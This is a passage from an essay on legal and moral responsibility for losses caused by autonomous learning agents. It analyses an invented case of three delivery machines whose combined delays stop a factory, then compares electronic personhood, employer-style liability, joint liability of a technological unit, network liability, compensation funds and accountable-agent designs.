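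If A had set a sensible maximum, tested the agent and watched its orders, and a loss had still occurred, the decision to use the agent would have been reasonable and nobody would be to blame. Matthias accepts this result for ordinary accidents. When a remotely controlled vehicle falls into a hole during a sandstorm on Mars, he thinks nobody is responsible and society bears the cost. Learning machines may make such cases more common, and a firm that profits from the machines has a weaker case for calling the losses bad luck.

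A firm can also assign responsibility in advance by appointing a manager who answers for everything its purchasing agent does, much as a captain answers for a ship. Matthias would object that the manager cannot control the agent's individual decisions. The appointment is fair if the manager accepts it freely, gets paid for it and has the power to limit the agent or switch it off. It gives the manager a duty to explain what went wrong and put it right, but does not make the manager guilty of a mistake that nobody could have foreseen.

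An injured person can be compensated even when no one is to blame, because strict liability requires no fault. Matthias mostly treats moral and legal responsibility together, so his conclusion covers both, but it is much weaker for the law. Few people consider it unjust that car keepers in Germany can owe compensation without fault, since they chose to run something dangerous and have insurance. Matthias himself mentions insurance and taxes as ways to spread the cost of accidents.

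Deciding who should be strictly liable is harder. Beckers and Teubner (2023), in *Responsibility for Algorithmic Misconduct*, object that the operator does not always create the risk, which may come from programmers, manufacturers or a whole network of firms. They also fear that strict liability for financial losses would go much too far, because the operator would have to pay for every loss its program caused, even if the program did nothing unlawful.

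### Three late machines

In this invented example, A receives castings through three firms. A warehouse firm's crane loads them, a haulier's driverless lorry brings them, and an unloading firm's robot carries them from the gate to the line. Each firm's contract with A allows its machine to be up to two hours late. A keeps enough castings in reserve to last five hours. In two years, the three delays together have never exceeded three hours.

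All three machines have learned from experience. The crane loads A's order last because A has never complained. When the lorry starts late, it charges its battery, since it will miss its slot at the gate anyway. The robot serves punctual lorries first. One night, each machine adds a delay of an hour and 50 minutes, so the castings arrive five and a half hours late, half an hour after A's line has run out of them. A's furnace has to cool down and heat up again, so the stoppage costs 60,000 euros.

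If any one machine had been half an hour faster, the line would have kept running. But each stayed within its limit, so no firm broke its contract. A's planner could have added up the three limits and kept six hours of castings in stock, though two years of records gave little reason to pay for the extra hour.

Part of the difficulty is older than learning machines. In 1980 the political theorist Dennis Thompson described the problem of many hands, which is that when many officials contribute to a decision, it is hard to say who is responsible for the result. Unlike the operators Matthias describes, who lack control of their machines, these officials control their own contributions.

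This case involves both the problem of many hands and the problem of learned behavior. If the machines had followed fixed rules that let each use its two hours, there would be no learning problem, but three firms would still each have contributed a little to the delay. If one company had run all three machines, it would at least be clear which company had to answer, but the machines' learned behavior could still have surprised it. Having someone watch the total delay could solve the problem of many hands, while learned behavior requires limits on what each machine may change, or regular checks of what it has changed.

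### Machines as legal persons

The European Parliament's *Civil Law Rules on Robotics* (2017), a resolution with recommendations to the European Commission, starts from a problem close to the one Matthias describes. Parliament considered that the more autonomous robots become, the less one can treat them as simple tools of a manufacturer, owner or user. It saw a similar problem in contract law, where machines choose their partners, negotiate terms and conclude contracts.

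They therefore asked the Commission to consider "a specific legal status for robots in the long run", as Out-Law's *Robots might have 'electronic persons' status under future EU laws* reported. The most sophisticated robots would become electronic persons that owe compensation for the damage they cause. Manufacturers, programmers, owners and users could contribute to a fund that pays this compensation, according to *Philosophical reflections on AI responsibility*, a paper from the Bavarian research institute bidt.

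In April 2018, more than 150 experts in robotics, law and ethics opposed the idea in an open letter to the Commission. They wrote that it overestimated what robots can do. A company, the obvious model for such a legal person, also has people who direct it. The bidt paper adds a philosophical objection, that responsibility presupposes reason, freedom and autonomy, which AI systems will not have in the foreseeable future. This is a good reason not to blame a machine but a weaker one not to make it pay, since a company can owe money without having a mind.

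Wagner (2018), in *Robot Liability*, makes an economic objection that is harder to answer. Electronic persons would shift the cost of accidents from the manufacturers, who design the algorithms, to the users. Supporters could reply that manufacturers should have to provide the money, but then the electronic person would be little more than a formality. Wagner sees more use for the idea if firms one day commonly sell robots and their software separately. It would then be up to an insurer to recover the money from whichever firm was responsible.

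In the castings case, giving the machines legal personality would change little. Suppose the crane, the lorry and the robot each own 10,000 euros. None of them broke a contract, so they owe A nothing. Even if the law made them pay without fault, A would recover only 30,000 of its 60,000 euros, and the three firms would lose only what they had already paid in.

The Expert Group on Liability and New Technologies advised the European Commission in *Liability for Artificial Intelligence and Other Emerging Digital Technologies* (2019) that legal personality for machines was unnecessary because existing persons or bodies can answer for the harm. The European Parliament abandoned the idea in its 2020 resolution on AI liability.

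### Liability as for an employee

A firm that employs a lorry driver often has to pay for the driver's mistakes at work. The expert group wanted firms to be equally liable for an autonomous machine used where they could have used a person. The machine would have to perform as well as a human helper. Once machines outperform people, the standard would be the performance of comparable technology that the firm could be expected to use.

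German tort law has no rule for robots comparable to its rules on helpers and animals. Wagner (2019) explained in a presentation for the German Ethics Council that the rule on helpers requires a human helper and the rule on animals requires an animal. He rejected an analogy with animals and discussed treating the robot as a "digital" helper. Beckers and Teubner would go further and give software agents a limited legal capacity, so that they could conclude contracts for a firm and breach its duties. The firm would owe compensation for those breaches, including for purely financial losses.

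Critics consider it unfair to make the user pay when others have shaped the machine's decisions. Beckers and Teubner reply that the user chose to delegate the task and so accepted the risk, while the manufacturer remains liable for defective products. Their argument is convincing if A selects an agent, sets its limits and can keep the same version, but less so if A rents an agent whose provider changes the model overnight.

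Whether A recovers anything for its furnace depends on what a good employee would have done. A human dispatcher at the haulier could also have used the two hours the contract allowed. But a dispatcher who saw that the crane was already nearly two hours late might well have phoned A, and A could have fetched castings from another site. If a court expects such a call, the lorry's failure to warn A falls below the human standard and the haulier may have to pay; otherwise, A bears the loss.

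### One unit made of several firms' machines

The expert group also considered accidents in which a victim cannot tell which of several linked machines caused the damage. It proposed treating the machines as a "commercial and technological unit" if their firms cooperate under a contract or in a similar way. If the victim could show that at least one element caused the damage in a way that triggers liability, but not which one, all the firms that might be liable would be jointly and severally liable.

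Three criteria help to decide whether a unit exists: joint or coordinated marketing, how much the elements depend on each other technically, and how specific or exclusive the combination is. A crane, lorry and robot that three firms advertise together as a package would be a good candidate, while three machines first connected through an online directory the night before would probably not be a unit.

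In the castings example, the proposal gives A nothing with a total delay of five and a half hours, because all three machines kept to their limits and no element triggered liability. With a total delay of six hours and ten minutes, at least one machine must have exceeded its two hours. If the handover times are missing and A cannot tell which machine it was, A could claim 60,000 euros from any of the three firms, provided they form a unit.

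Under joint liability, two of the firms might share the cost of a breach that only the third committed, which could make small firms reluctant to connect their machines to anyone else's. But the firms are much better placed than A to keep records, and they can agree among themselves on how to divide a loss. The law firm Hannes Snellman expects joint liability to encourage manufacturers to build logging into their products, because they will need the records to settle accounts with each other.

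### Liability of the network

Beckers and Teubner propose a different form of joint responsibility for work in which nobody can separate the contributions of people and programs. In their example, a team of journalists uses software to search leaked documents and wrongly accuses a company of tax offences, even though the software works as intended and the journalists check its results carefully.

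The law would attribute the wrongful decision to the group of people and programs as a whole. It would then make the members of the network behind the group pay, because they built, control and profit from it. The injured company would normally sue the software's producer or a firm that controls the network through its contracts. That firm could recover part of the money from the others, whose shares would depend on their economic benefit and control.

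Economists tend to distrust collective actors of this kind because they think only individuals make decisions. Beckers and Teubner respond with sociological research on how groups come to act as a unit. A more serious, practical objection is that nobody has a ready measure of control, so insurers would struggle to set a premium.

This proposal does not cover the night of the late castings if only machines were involved. It might apply if a shift leader at A had spent the night rearranging gate slots on the agents' suggestions and the result was unlawful. A would then be part of the network itself. If a court assigned 40% of the loss to A and 20% to each of the other three firms, A would recover 36,000 euros and bear the remaining 24,000.

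### Insurance and a common fund

Beckers and Teubner propose a fund for harm that arises only from the interplay of machines. Their model case is the brief American stock market crash of May 2010. A trader's false orders helped trigger it, but similarly programmed trading software caused most of the damage by reinforcing its own reactions. Firms in the sector would pay into the fund according to market share, and a public authority would manage it. The authority could also order changes, such as slowing the programs down, making their actions reversible or, as a last resort, shutting a system off. Beckers and Teubner take this from the American Superfund, which deals with polluted land.

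The expert group made a narrower recommendation, for compulsory liability insurance where harm is frequent or severe and the operator is unlikely to be able to pay. A fund would help victims who have a valid claim but cannot collect the money. Neither would help A, because both pay only if somebody is liable. A's own business interruption policy may not pay either, since such policies commonly require damage to property.

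Even Beckers and Teubner's fund might not compensate A. It pays only if the machines' combined decisions breached a legal duty, so investors, for example, cannot claim for ordinary price swings. A would have to identify a duty that the three machines' combined decisions breached, even though no single machine breached its own duty.

A fund can also weaken the incentive to be careful. If 1,000 firms shared A's loss equally, each would pay 60 euros, and the haulier would be unlikely to change its software to avoid that. The authority can address this by ordering changes, but that depends on officials who understand the machines and hear about a stoppage at a single plant.

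| Proposal | Who pays for the stoppage | Who has a reason to prevent a repeat | Who owes A an explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal personality | A, unless the machines must pay without fault | Mainly A | Nobody clearly; a machine's owner could point to the machine |
| Liability as for an employee | A, or the haulier if it should have warned A | The haulier, if courts expect a warning | The haulier, if A sues |
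| Commercial and technological unit | A; all three firms if one of them exceeded its limit | All three, if they form a unit | All three, since each wants to show that it kept to its limit |
| Network liability | A and the three firms by share, if people were closely involved | Each member, in proportion to its share | The firm that controls the network, if there is one |
| Common fund | The fund, if the machines together breached a duty | The authority, and the firms it gives orders to | The firms, but to the authority |

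Firm A usually bears the loss. This is acceptable between businesses because A saved money by keeping a small reserve and can add an hour to it. A passer-by injured by three machines together could not protect herself this way. The expert group recommended strict liability for operators, especially for machines in public spaces that can cause significant harm. That rule would matter far more to her than to A.

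A can also change the result by contract. It could sign one agreement with all three firms that limits the total delay to four hours and makes the haulier responsible for meeting that limit. The haulier would then owe compensation for that night and have a reason to watch the crane and the robot, but it would also charge for the risk.

### Agents that ask each other for explanations

Cranefield and Oren (2026), in *Designing for Accountable Agents*, propose that software agents should themselves be able to give accounts and demand them. They draw on research into human institutions, where one party reports what it did, the other questions the report, and a judgment follows. The remedy may be a correction, compensation, a sanction or a change that prevents a repeat. To prepare for this, an agent would have to record its options and reasons at each decision.

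In an invented example of an earthquake rescue, a supply robot makes way for a rescue robot, meets an obstacle that is missing from its map and arrives hours late. The human operator asks why it did not request a new aerial survey. The robot answers that its map was two hours old, and its rules allow a request only if the map is at least a day old. The operator lowers the threshold to one hour and tells the drones to fly more often by postponing their maintenance. A few days later, several drones fail for lack of maintenance. The operator's supervisor then requires operators to consult a technician first.

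A's agent could question the three machines in the same way. The robot would report that it had put the lorry last because the lorry was late, and the lorry would report that it had charged its battery because the crane was late. Each answer is reasonable alone, but together they reveal the pattern. The remedy could be a running total of the delay in every handover message, with a rule that no machine may add to it after three hours. Cranefield and Oren note that a party that is not liable may still have to change something, which makes their proposal useful when nobody is clearly at fault.

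Under proposals in earlier research, an agent could state what it needs before it accepts a goal. The lorry could accept a delivery for six o'clock on condition that the crane finishes by three. If the crane were late, A would learn of it at three and have time to find other castings.

*Designing for Accountable Agents* is a research agenda and does not test such a system. It lists open problems, including how much an agent should record, when an inquiry is worthwhile, and how to judge whether an account is sound. It also warns that each inquiry can add another layer of rules. Inquiries between firms are harder because the haulier may not want A to know which other customers its lorry served first, and its lawyers may restrict what its agent can admit. A sanction against a program has no effect on its owner unless the owner loses money or business.

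The accounts could still make it easier to hold people responsible. A manager at the haulier who receives the lorry's account the next morning can no longer say that nobody knows why it waited. A could require in its contracts that each firm's agent answer questions about any delay of more than an hour, and that a named employee with authority to change the agent's settings confirm the answers.
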